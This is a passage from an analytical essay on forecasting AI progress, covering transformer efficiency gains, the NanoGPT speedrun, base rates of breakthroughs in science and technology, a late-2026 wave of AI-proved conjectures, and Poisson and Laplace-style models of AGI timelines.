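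These figures are weak evidence of a heavy tail, because the result depends on which estimate of the transformer's gain is used. Under a power law with exponent a, the largest advance is at least y times the size of the second largest with probability y^(−a). The transformer's gain is 8.5 doublings and the Chinchilla correction's is 1.9, a ratio of 4.5. The chance of a ratio at least that high is 22% if a is 1 and 5% if a is 2, which slightly favours the heavier tail. But Ho and colleagues estimated a 7.2-fold gain for the transformer (interval 3.3 to 45.7), or about 2.8 doublings. That estimate lowers the ratio to 1.5 and changes the chances to 66% and 44%, which favours neither value.

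### Why the transformer has no fixed size

The loss of both designs falls as a power of compute, but the transformer's falls faster. Gundlach and colleagues subtracted 1.9 from each loss, since even a perfect model could not predict text with certainty. They fitted the remainder as 39.7 × C^(−0.067) for the LSTM and 74.9 × C^(−0.089) for a transformer built in the style of 2017, where C is the number of operations. Setting the two equal shows how much compute the LSTM needs to match the transformer. Dividing that by the transformer's own compute gives the gain:

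gain = (39.7/74.9)^(1/0.067) × C^(0.089/0.067 − 1).

The last exponent is about 0.33, so the gain rises 4.5-fold for every hundredfold increase in compute. The gain is about 14 at 10¹⁶ operations, 62 at 10¹⁸, 280 at 10²⁰ and 1,300 at 10²².

Gundlach and colleagues put the gain at about 77 for the compute of 2017. For 2023 they calculate 1,309, which they factor into 352 for the transformer and 3.7 for the Chinchilla correction. The correction assumes that developers had been using the wrong balance of model size and data. It also grows with scale, from 1.0 (no benefit) at 10¹⁹ operations to 1.8 at 10²¹ by their formula.

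A forecaster who counted only gains of at least 100 would have left the transformer out in 2017 and included it by 2023, so a size threshold needs to specify an amount of compute as well as a gain.

Ho and colleagues probably found a smaller gain partly because they assumed in their equation that a transformer lowers the loss by the same percentage at every scale. Under that assumption, the gain can grow only slightly with scale, and their estimate rises from 6.6 at 10²² operations to 7.2 at 10²⁵.

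If gains grow with compute, measured progress can continue even when nobody has any new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that use the same algorithm with more and more compute. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. A steady rise in efficiency is therefore weak evidence that new ideas are arriving steadily.

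### How far to trust the reconstruction

The largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million weights and took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ operations to train. The 2023 estimate is for more than 60,000 times as much compute. If the difference between the two fitted exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the results at 10¹⁶ operations held fixed, the total gain would range from 485 to 35,860. If the rest of the fit were held fixed instead, the range would be 17 to 2.16 million. In both cases, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for most of the gain.

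The results also depend on one baseline, a single-layer LSTM. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and much less time on LSTMs, so better LSTM settings could narrow the gap. The passages in the experiments were only 128 tokens long, and longer ones would probably favour the transformer. The estimated gain from refinements made since 2017 is 1.33 when calculated from the fitted curves and 2.7 when calculated from individual training runs.

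Some important advances are missing. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that reasoning models are worth a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, though they cost more to run. Including them would reduce the transformer's share from 72% to 56% and make reasoning models the second-largest advance.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

People who think that progress comes from many small improvements often point to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Under the rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024), contestants use eight Nvidia H100 chips and must reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed set of web text. They can change almost anything except the data.

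| Date | Record | Total speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | 1 |
| January 2025 | 2.93 minutes | 15 |
| Autumn 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds | 19 |
| Before 28 October 2026 | 39.9 seconds | 68 |
| 28 October 2026 | 6.7 seconds | 403 |

The first fifteenfold speed-up in the NanoGPT speedrun took twenty steps. The largest step supplied 14% of the speed-up on a log scale and combined four changes. Progress then stalled near three minutes until July 2025, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, and a further series of small changes followed. Most of the 2025 records that Brunborg (2026) lists in *N-gram hinted language modeling* cut the time by 0.2% to 5%.

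Brunborg's own record gives the model hints from n-grams, which are short runs of tokens, and makes training six times as fast in one step. It accounts for 30% of the speed-up since May 2024 on a log scale, and it is 4.7 times as large as the biggest of the first twenty records. That ratio is close to the one between the transformer and the Chinchilla correction. The day before this record, the contest looked like good evidence for smooth progress.

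A power law would have allowed for such a jump. One fitted to the nine largest of the first twenty steps has an a of 1.4 and predicts a sixfold speed-up about once in 130 records. The contest had 77 records by March 2026 and has had more since. An exponential distribution with the same average step would predict such a speed-up about once in 500,000 records. But the 95% interval for a is 0.64 to 2.46, so the power-law forecast could be anything from once in 14 records to once in 2,700. Choosing a suitable distribution is also easy after seeing the jump.

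N-gram hints may mainly help small models, since large models learn common word sequences anyway. Jordan and colleagues accept that some of the contest's methods are unlikely to work at scale. When they applied the October 2024 methods to a model twelve times as large, matching the original GPT-2 cost 2.5 times less than with the standard code. The speed-up on the small model at that point was 3.4 to 3.8 times.

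A method's measured gain also may not reflect its importance. Muon, a new optimiser from the contest's third record, cut the time by only 21%. Developers have since used it to train large models such as Kimi K2, so it might count as an advance if judged by adoption.

### Whether the two views conflict

The two sets of evidence mostly agree at the scale of the speedrun. A follow-up post by the same research team, *measuring the dark energy of ai progress*, estimates that efficiency at the scale of GPT-2 improved 1.61-fold a year from 2019 to 2026. The experiments with LSTMs and transformers imply 1.58-fold a year for models of about that size from 2012 to 2023. The post also finds no method in the speedrun whose gain depends strongly on scale, which fits the earlier finding that most refinements give about the same gain at every scale.

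The two estimates agree less well over the four years they both cover. From 2019 to 2023, the experiments account for a 2.85-fold gain, but the speedrun's average rate implies a 6.77-fold gain. Some of the difference may come from tricks that work only in the contest. According to the post, the experiments also probably missed some innovations. If the missing factor of 2.4 is real and applies at every scale, the transformer's share of the reconstructed total drops only from 72% to 65%.

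Neither approach provides much information about the effect of better data, which the contest's rules exclude. Andrej Karpathy, who wrote the contest's starting code, calculates that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-2 fell 600-fold in seven years, from about $43,000 to $73 (quoted in Willison, 2026). Cheaper hardware accounts for roughly a factor of ten. That leaves a factor of 60 for algorithms and data together, or 1.8-fold a year. The follow-up post estimates a two- to fourfold gain from improving the quality of the data without changing the amount.

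The views do conflict if someone uses the speedrun to argue that large advances are no longer needed or no longer happen. The contest began seven years after the transformer and keeps the model small, so its records would not reflect an advance that helps only at scale. Suppose a new design saves no compute at 10¹⁸ operations, but its gain grows with compute as fast as the transformer's did. It would never set a speedrun record, yet at 10²² operations it would need only a twentieth of the compute that the existing design needs.

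## Borrowing base rates from physics, biology, mathematics and technology

Machine learning has had too few large advances for forecasters to estimate how often they arrive or how their sizes are distributed. Physics, biology, mathematics and technology have longer records, so a forecaster can treat one of them as a reference class (a set of comparable past cases) and borrow its base rate. These rates range from several advances a year to one in a thousand years, mostly because they are based on counts of different things. A long-standing rate can also stop applying quickly, as happened in mathematics in late 2026.

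### Choosing a reference class

Beck's *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?* quotes the logician John Venn, who pointed out in 1876 that every event belongs to many classes. The cases in a narrow class resemble the event more closely, but there are fewer of them. For example, advances in deep learning since 2010 form a narrow class with only a handful of cases, while inventions since the pyramids form a large class that has little in common with machine learning.

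Another field's history is a fair guide to machine learning if the list of its advances counts ones of about the same size, the field is about as mature, and the amount of research that went into it is known. Maturity matters because researchers tend to find the easy things first. Machine learning is about seventy years old, but much of the research is recent. If its workforce had always doubled every seven years, half of all the work ever done in the field would date from the past seven.

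A base rate also fails when conditions change. Beck gives the example of American inflation early in the COVID-19 pandemic. A forecaster could have noted that inflation had exceeded 5% in 15 of the past 73 years, or in none of the past 30, but neither period included a comparable pandemic, and inflation then surged. Beck still advises forecasters to keep the base rate when in doubt, and suggests comparing several reference classes, as Tom Davidson did in a 2021 forecast of AGI.

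### Rates from physics and biology

Zhou and colleagues tested disruption indices on honoured papers, which provide one list for physics and one for biology. The physics list includes 51 papers from 1990 to 2020 that the *Physical Review* journals chose as milestones, and the biology list includes 196 from the same years that are associated with the Lasker Awards for medicine. The table compares both lists with the Nobel Prizes. Its last column assumes 100,000 active physicists and 500,000 active biomedical researchers, which are round numbers for illustration.

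| List | Period | Entries | Per year | Researcher-years per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Physical Review* milestones | 1990–2020 | 51 papers | 1.6 | 61,000 |
| Lasker Awards | 1990–2020 | 196 papers | 6.3 | 79,000 |
| Nobel Prize in Physics | 1901–2025 | 119 prizes | 0.95 | 105,000 |
| Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine | 1901–2025 | 116 prizes | 0.93 | 539,000 |

The physics milestone rate, sixteen papers a decade, is about 35 times the rate that the coding rule gave for machine learning, which was two advances in 42 years. The gap comes from the milestone list's lower threshold, not from physics being 35 times more productive. A similar list for machine learning might contain roughly as many papers if it included Adam, residual networks and generative adversarial networks. A forecaster therefore cannot use such a list to estimate when the next advance on the scale of the transformer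 will come.

The yearly figures for the prizes come mostly from their rules. The Nobel committees give one prize per field per year, and most of the years without one fell during the world wars. The Lasker Foundation usually gives one award for basic research and one for clinical research, so a rate of 6.3 papers a year means several papers share an award. The *Physical Review* journals have no yearly quota, but their editors decided how long the list should be and chose only from their own journals.

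A fixed number of prizes makes the rate of prizes per researcher misleading. If a field grows from 1,000 researchers to 100,000 while the committee still gives one prize a year, prizes per researcher fall by 99%, even if each researcher is as productive as before. The number of prizes therefore can't show whether discovery has sped up or slowed down, but the importance of the winning discoveries might.

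### Comparing Nobel discoveries across decades

Stripe co-founder Patrick Collison and the physicist Michael Nielsen tried to measure that importance in 2018. For *Science Is Getting Less Bang for Its Buck*, published in The Atlantic, they asked 93 physicists from leading departments which of two Nobel-winning discoveries was more important. The physicists judged 1,370 pairs, including the neutron and the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. Each decade's score was the probability that a discovery from that decade was judged more important than one from another decade.

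Physics scored highest from the 1910s to the 1930s, when physicists developed quantum mechanics. Chemistry and medicine showed at most a small improvement in the second half of the century. The survey ended with the 1980s because too few later discoveries had won prizes. Collison and Nielsen concluded that science was producing its most important discoveries at a nearly constant rate while the number of scientists and their funding had grown enormously, so each scientist or dollar was achieving much less.

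The prize quota makes this result stronger. Suppose an early period produces N₁ discoveries and a later one N₂, all from the same distribution of importance, and the committee picks the best from each. The later winner is more important with probability N₂/(N₁ + N₂), whatever the shape of the distribution. If the later period had ten times as many discoveries, its winner should be judged better 91% of the time, but post-war physics winners were judged better far less often than that.

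But relying on the 91% means assuming that physicists can judge old and new discoveries by the same standard. Researchers have had several more decades to build on the discovery of the neutron, and every physicist learned about it as a student. A discovery from the 1980s may look smaller because less has been built on it. The prizes also leave out most of computer science, which attracted many talented people after the war. Pairwise comparisons give only a ranking, so a slight difference in importance counts as much as a huge one.

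Scott Alexander, in *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018), accepted the pattern but disputed that anything had gone wrong. He argued that steady progress from exponentially growing effort is so common across fields that we should expect it by default. This gives forecasters a reason to count exposure in calendar years, since a rate per researcher taken from a field's early decades would predict far too many advances later.

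### Research effort per unit of progress

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured the same pattern without asking anyone to judge importance. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), they define research productivity as

research productivity = growth rate of output ÷ effective number of researchers.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" calculates the effective number of researchers by dividing spending on research by the wage of a highly skilled worker. Its best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s, so research productivity fell by about 6.8% a year. For the American economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while growth has slowed, and research productivity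 has fallen by a factor of 41, or about 5% a year. Research productivity also fell by most of the paper's measures for crop yields and medicine.

Alexey Guzey and colleagues replied in 2021 that total factor productivity, the measure of output for the whole economy, is unsuitable for measuring innovation. It is the economic growth left after subtracting the contributions of labour and capital, so recessions, regulation and data errors also affect it. This is a good objection to the 41-fold figure but not to the result for chips, which rests on a physical count.

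Another objection, which does apply to chips, is that the formula uses percentage growth and so treats the step from 1,000 transistors to 2,000 as equal to the step from a billion to two billion. Over 43 years of Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip grew by a factor of about three million. Productivity measured as transistors added per researcher rose more than 150,000-fold. Neither unit is correct for every purpose, but percentages suit machine learning better because compute-equivalent gains multiply.

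In the earlier example of a field whose workforce doubles in seven years, the forecast was two advances if each took the same effort as the last, and one if each took twice as much. At the rate of decline for chips, each would take 1.6 times as much effort, and the forecast would be about 1.2.

That number is only as reliable as the comparison behind it. Bloom and colleagues measured how hard it became to keep improving an existing product. A fundamental advance often starts a new line of improvement in which progress is easy again, as the transistor did after the vacuum tube. So research productivity can fall within each line even while new lines keep appearing at a steady rate.

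### Jumps in technological trends

In *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for sudden jumps instead of important ideas. It measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it contains. For example, a record might stand at 600 after rising by two units a year. If an invention takes it to 800 five years later, the gain of 200 units is worth 100 years of progress. Subtracting the five years that passed leaves a discontinuity of 95 years.

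The researchers started with inventions that they or others thought might have caused a jump, found data on 38 related trends, and looked for discontinuities of at least ten years. They called a discontinuity robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new point departed from it. By April 2020 they had found 63 events, ten of which produced a robust discontinuity of more than a century. Grace (2020), who led the work, divides the other 53 into five robust discontinuities of between ten and a hundred years and 48 cases in which the earlier trend was too unclear to tell whether the new point departed from it.

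| Event | Date | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | 2650 BC | Height of structures |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of ships |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of short messages |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of short messages |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Length of bridge span |
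| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Power of explosives by weight |
| Intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction |

Nine of these ten events fall in the 170 years before the investigation ended, or one every 19 years. This rate does not measure how often large jumps occur in technology. The researchers deliberately chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so AI Impacts describes the results as a "loose upper bound" for similar trends. Searching more trends would also have found more events, so the count of ten depends on how long the team searched.

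The base rate also depends on whether discontinuities are counted per year or per data point. AI Impacts finds an average of 0.001 large robust discontinuities per trend per year, and that 1.4% of new data points are such discontinuities. The NanoGPT speedrun had 77 records by March 2026, less than two years after it began. Over that time, the expected number of large robust discontinuities is about 0.002 using the yearly rate and about one using the rate per data point.

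The result can also change with the shape of the expected trend. The *Great Eastern* was 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes were growing linearly or exponentially. If they followed a hyperbola, a curve that rises towards infinity as it approaches a fixed date, the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead. Grace thinks naval ships fit the hyperbola better.

The list includes many events that were not fundamental advances and omits many that were. The *Great Eastern* was just a very large ship, and it lost money. Aeroplanes improved gradually from 1903 but did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly the whole way, and by then they were much faster than ships. Penicillin caused no discontinuity in American deaths from syphilis. AlexNet, the 2012 network that brought deep learning to image recognition, did not cause a ten-year discontinuity in error rates, although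 the earlier trend covered only two years.

Nuclear weapons and the 1987 superconductor did depend on new basic science. After glancing at a list, Grace guesses that the 20th century had about 70 basic advances of comparable importance. If so, only about 3% of them led to one of the ten jumps. The true share could be higher, since the team checked only 38 trends.

Measuring jumps in years of earlier progress also works much better for slow trends than for fast ones. Explosives improved about fourfold over a thousand years, and then nuclear weapons made them more than 2,000 times as powerful by weight. In language models, Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms halved the compute needed every 8.4 months. At that pace, an advance would need to bring a gain of about 10⁴³ to equal a century of progress. The transformer's 352-fold gain at the scale of 2023 would count as six years,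 too little even for the list of lesser events. A low rate of century-long jumps therefore does not imply that advances like the transformer are rare.

### How long conjectures used to stay open

Mathematics has better records. A conjecture has a precise statement, a date when it was posed and, if it has been settled, a date for that too. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* reports on a set of conjectures that AI Impacts collected from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated in 2020. The researchers used a Kaplan–Meier estimator, which can include problems that are still unsolved. For each age at which a conjecture was settled, the estimator takes the share of still-open conjectures that stayed open, then multiplies these shares together.

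The share of conjectures still open after t years closely followed

S(t) = 2^(−t/117),

a half-life of 117 years. An open conjecture had the same chance of resolution every year, about 0.59%, no matter how old it was. From a list of 500 open conjectures, a forecaster would expect about three solutions a year.

Bergal notes several biases, including that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, which would make the estimated half-life too short, and that conjectures may become famous because they resist solution, which would make it too long. Bergal suggests that the estimate could help set expectations for open theoretical problems in AI, to the extent that they resemble problems in mathematics.

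### What happened between October and December 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model on 372 open problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that the papers fully solve 63% of the 372 problems and settle special cases of another 27%. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

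The release included 90 problems from a list of the 500 most important in mathematics. At the old rate of just under three a year, mathematicians would have needed about 33 years to solve that many. AI systems drew up the list, so its ranking is open to question, but no plausible change to the ranking would reduce the number of listed problems in the release from 90 to three.

One of the 372 results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot posed in 2002. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximations is as hard as the hardest problems in a large class called NP. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026), a theoretical computer scientist, quotes his wife Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years. She found the paper containing the proof almost unreadable without AI help, but said that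 it introduces a "completely new bizarre code". The proof checker Lean accepted the proof.

Three other well-known problems followed within two months:

- The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture says, roughly, that a certain kind of function cannot depend only a little on each of its inputs. As Aaronson (2026) explains in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, it rules out very large quantum speed-ups for yes-or-no questions about most random inputs.
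- Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude came as 17 million lines of Lean code. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it a day later. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several independent programs had checked the proof.
- The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture turned out to be false. OpenAI's model found a space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. Lean checked one such counterexample, and the papers argue that there are infinitely many, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026).

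The table compares the old half-life with how long each of these problems had been open. The last problem dates from 1982, when Michael Freedman settled the continuous version of the question.

| Problem | Open since | Settled | Years open | Chance of staying open that long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique Games | 2002 | October 2026 | 24 | 87% |
| Aaronson–Ambainis | 2009 | November 2026 | 17 | 90% |
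| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | November 2026 | 167 | 37% |
| Smooth four-dimensional Poincaré | 1982 | December 2026 | 44 | 77% |

None of these ages is unusual. The old rate failed because so many problems were solved at once, and the earlier data showed no sign that this would happen. Even METR's August count had provided only weak evidence of acceleration.

Experts did not see it coming much better. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recounts that someone at a dinner on 19 November asked him whether an AI proof of the hypothesis was still several years away. He replied that nobody could be sure of such things any more, and woke the next morning to news of the proof. Days later OpenAI proved that the time needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows as n^(9/4). In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) recalls colleagues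 who were extremely confident that the exponent was 2. He says he had never expected proving it was above 2 to be much easier than settling P versus NP, the most famous question in theoretical computer science.

These results did not arrive independently, as a Poisson process requires. On 23 November Anthropic released a proof of Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic relative of P versus NP, and OpenAI released one later the same day. The two proofs give different numerical bounds, according to *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026). Both companies' models had become good enough at about the same time, and both companies were trying the same famous problems. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who hurried to publish their own milestone when they heard rumours of the AI proof.

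The burst is no better a base rate than the old half-life. OpenAI's model solved or partly solved about 9% of the problems it was given. The easiest problems for such a model are now gone, so running it on the rest would produce fewer results. Future rates depend on how fast the models improve and how many new problems people pose.

Calendar time was also a poor measure of exposure. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation, which Leech and colleagues very roughly value at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each result cost about $1,100 to $11,000, including failures. A single company could therefore make thousands of serious attempts within weeks, whereas a famous conjecture might once have received a few each year.

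### From proofs to experiments

A computer can check a finished mathematical proof with little computation and near certainty, but to test a new machine learning training method, researchers have to train models with it. Testing 4,000 methods at 10²² operations each would take 4 × 10²⁵ operations, about as much as one of the largest training runs of 2023.

At 10¹⁸ operations each, the same 4,000 tests would together use less compute than a single test at 10²². Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer already had a 62-fold advantage over the LSTM at 10¹⁸ operations, so a search using small experiments could have found it. But such a search would miss a method that helps only in large models.

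The time that experiments take limits how much faster thinking can help. If a share f of a project's time goes into thinking and programming, and AI makes that part s times as fast, the whole project speeds up by

1 / (1 − f + f/s).

If f is 60% and thinking becomes ten times as fast, the project goes 2.2 times as fast. Even if thinking took no time, the project would go only 2.5 times as fast. In mathematics f is close to 1, so there is hardly any such limit. But the formula assumes that researchers keep running the same experiments, and AI that chose better ones could speed up the project by more than this.

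The problems also differ in how well they are defined. Mathematicians had stated all four conjectures exactly, so everyone knew what would count as a solution. Nobody has stated as exactly what an advance in continual learning must achieve, and the transformer was not an answer to a question that the field had posed decades earlier. The results of 2026 are strong evidence that AI can solve well-defined problems, but weaker evidence that it can find the right problem.

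They do not show that AI can only rearrange known ideas, since Moshkovitz saw a new construction in the proof of Unique Games. One of the two routes to the Poincaré result, by contrast, uses "lasagna modules", which Morrison and two colleagues had defined in earlier papers (Morrison 2026, *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*). Even combining existing tools could be enough for a fundamental advance in machine learning, since the transformer was built largely from existing parts.

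A forecaster should therefore not treat the historical rate in machine learning as a ceiling. The confidence interval around a rate accounts for chance variation in a small sample, but not for a change in who or what does the research. There is also no good reason to multiply the rate for machine learning by the jump in mathematics. A more useful sign would be how many methods proposed by AI still save compute when developers use them in much larger models.

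## Turning an arrival rate into an AI timeline

The Poisson formula converts a known arrival rate into the probability of at least one advance by a given date. In machine learning, the rate is estimated from a handful of events, so the forecast has to allow for a true rate well above or below the estimate.

### A rule for short records

The oldest method is Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession. After S successes in T trials, it puts the probability of success on the next trial at (S + 1)/(T + 2), as if the forecaster had seen one more success and one more failure. The rule fails for events spread over time, because its answer depends on the length of a trial, which is arbitrary. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) gives the example of a region that has gone ten years without an earthquake. If a trial is a decade, the chance of another quiet decade is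 2/3. If a trial is a year, the chance is 11/21, or 52%, and it falls towards 50% as trials get shorter.

Sevilla and Erdil replace the trials with a Poisson process whose rate, λ, is unknown. They need a prior, which is a distribution for λ before any data come in, and choose one proportional to 1/λ because it stays the same whether the forecaster measures time in days or in years. The likelihood of seeing S events in T years is proportional to λ^S e^(−λT). Multiplying the two gives the updated distribution

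f(λ) ∝ λ^(S−1) e^(−λT).

For a given λ, the chance of no event in the next t years is e^(−λt). Averaging this over f(λ) gives

P(none in t years) = (T/(T + t))^S = (1 + t/T)^(−S).

With no events on record, this formula gives zero probability to an event ever happening. Sevilla and Erdil therefore add one imaginary event, which raises the exponent to S + 1. But if the record starts at the first event on the list, that event was certain to be there and carries no information about the rate, so they subtract one, which returns the exponent to S.

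Including the imaginary event changes a forecast a lot when the list of past events is short. Sevilla and Erdil leave it out when they forecast large earthquakes in Chile from the three since 2010, and get a 38% chance of none in the next seven and a half years. The exponent they recommend in the same article would give 23%. They also warn that the rule overestimates the chance of an event if there are good reasons to expect a long wait and the record is still short.

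### Lindy's law and Alexander's argument

If the record contains a single event and starts with it, the chance of another within t years is

t / (T + t).

This is Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something that has lasted T years will probably last about T more. The median wait is T, and there is a 25% chance that the wait is shorter than T/3.

On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander uses Lindy's law to argue against people who think AGI must be far away because it needs a new paradigm. The transformer is nine years old, so the law gives a median wait of nine years for another advance as large, and a 3/12, or 25%, chance of one within three years. He dates deep learning to sixteen years ago, which gives a median of sixteen years and a 25% chance within about five. Since people who expect LLMs alone to reach AGI also tend to think it will take three to five years, he concludes that the need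 for a new paradigm is no excuse for ignoring the risk.

Under the same law, the next advance as large as the transformer has a 25% chance of taking more than 27 years and a 10% chance of taking more than 81, and the average wait is infinite. Alexander calls the law "a useful upper bound" because he expects the growth of AI research to shorten the wait, but the law does not rule out a very long one.

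Alexander also makes a second argument, which fits poorly with the first. He thinks laboratories won't risk a new paradigm while LLMs still turn more computing power into better results. If scaling stopped working, he expects they would spend a few months trying existing proposals, and progress would resume. If that is right, the past nine years are weak evidence of how long the search would take after scaling failed, because the leading laboratories have hardly been searching. Some companies are taking the risk now, though, including LeCun's AMI Labs.

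### Longer lists

Lindy's law uses only the latest advance, but the full rule can use a whole list of advances, and its result then depends heavily on the choice of list.

| Advances counted | Number | Years | Exponent | Chance of another within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer only, from 2017 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 36% |
| Deep learning and the transformer, from 2010 | 2 | 17 | 2 | 40% |
| Alexander's list from 2010 | 4 | 17 | 4 | 64% |
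| Alexander's list from 1967 | 5 | 60 | 5 | 33% |
| The coding rule, 1980 to 2021 | 2 | 42 | 3 | 29% |

Starting Alexander's list in 1967 adds one advance, the multi-layer perceptron, but also 43 years with no listed advances, so the chance falls from 64% to 33%. A constant rate is hard to believe over this longer period, because all four later advances would then fall in the last 17 of the 60 years only 0.6% of the time. Either the rate has risen or the list omits earlier advances, such as backpropagation. If the rate has risen, the forecaster should start later, but if the list has gaps, starting in 2010 only makes a well-remembered period look unusually productive.

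The 64% is the chance of another advance at least as notable as RLHF or reasoning models, but most people who say that AGI needs a new paradigm would not consider one of those enough. The 40% is the better figure for an advance on the scale of deep learning or the transformer. Clustering would make all of these percentages less reliable, because the rule assumes that advances arrive independently.

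### When AGI needs several advances

Suppose advances arrive at a known rate of one every seven years and AGI needs k more of them. The chance of getting there within t years is the chance that a Poisson count with mean m = t/7 is at least k:

P = 1 − e^(−m) (1 + m + m²/2! + … + m^(k−1)/(k−1)!).

| Advances needed | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 76% | 4.9 years |
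| 2 | 16% | 42% | 11.7 years |
| 3 | 4% | 17% | 18.7 years |

Needing three advances instead of one nearly quadruples the median wait and cuts the chance of success within five years by a factor of about fourteen. Short-term forecasts are therefore very sensitive to k, the number of advances needed.

Uncertainty about the rate lengthens the wait further. If the only evidence is one advance T years ago, the chance of at least k more within t years is (t/(T + t))^k. With T = 7, the median waits for one, two and three advances rise to 7, 17 and 27 years. Hassabis forecasts AGI within two to three years, after perhaps one or two more big breakthroughs. With T = 9, the number of years since the transformer, the formula gives a 25% chance of at least one comparable advance within three years and a 6% chance of at least two. Anyone who accepts both his timeline and his count of missing breakthroughs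 must think that the rate has risen sharply, that the missing breakthroughs are smaller than the transformer, or that laboratories have already found them.

These calculations also count every advance as a step towards AGI. If only one in three is of the right kind, one advance every seven years means a useful one every 21, and the median wait for the first is 14.6 years. The wait is shorter if separate teams look for each missing piece at the same time. If three particular advances are needed and each takes seven years on average, the median wait for all three is 11 years, compared with 18.7 if the field finds them one at a time.

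### The delay before an advance is ready

A new method also takes time to develop after publication. The simplest correction adds this delay to the wait. If advances arrive once every seven years on average and each takes two years to develop, the next one must be published within three years to be ready within five. The chance of that is 35%, compared with 51% with no delay.

This correction assumes that no advance already made will become usable during the forecast period, which a forecaster can rarely know. Few people in early 2018 could have said that the transformer would replace most other language models. Similarly, an advance from 2025 could be ready in 2027 even though hardly anyone recognises it today. If such unrecognised advances are as common as the average rate implies, they exactly offset the ones that will arrive too late to be ready, and the chance returns to 51%, because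 a constant delay doesn't change the expected number of advances that become usable in a given period.

ChatGPT came five years after the transformer. If other advances take as long to become ready, any that are ready by the end of 2031 must already exist. Alexander expects a much shorter delay next time.

### Davidson's forecast from 2021

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied this kind of reasoning to AGI. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and heard each year only how much effort had gone into the field and that nobody had yet built AGI. He asks what probability this person could reasonably assign, at the end of 2020, to AGI by 2036.

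With yearly trials, Laplace's rule gives a chance of failure of 65/66 for the first year, 66/67 for the second and so on. Over sixteen years these multiply to 65/81, so the rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out that in 1956 the same rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% within ten.

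Davidson's solution was to set the first-trial probability, the chance of success in the first year, by looking at other technologies. He considered ambitious goals that a serious scientific field was trying to reach, and inventions that had transformed work and society. He favoured values from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 and used 1 in 300 for his central estimate. If the first-trial probability is 1/X and n years have passed without success, the chance of AGI in the next t years is

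t / (X + n − 1 + t).

With X = 300, n = 64 and t = 16, the formula gives 16/379, or 4%. It is Lindy's law applied to a longer run of failures. A first-trial probability of 1 in 300 has the same effect as assuming that researchers had already failed for 299 years before 1956.

He then replaced calendar years with two other kinds of exposure. In one version, a trial is a 1% increase in the total researcher-years so far. In the other, it is a 1% increase in the largest amount of compute anyone has used to develop an AI system.

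| Exposure | Low first-trial probability | Central | High | High, starting in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Both alternatives give higher chances of AGI by 2036 because Davidson expected researchers and compute to grow quickly, and a doubling of either counts as about 70 trials however long it takes. He gave each of the three exposures a weight of 30%, left 10% for the possibility that AGI can't be built, and got about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. He described these weights as intuitive, and other choices he found plausible gave chances from 1% to 18%.

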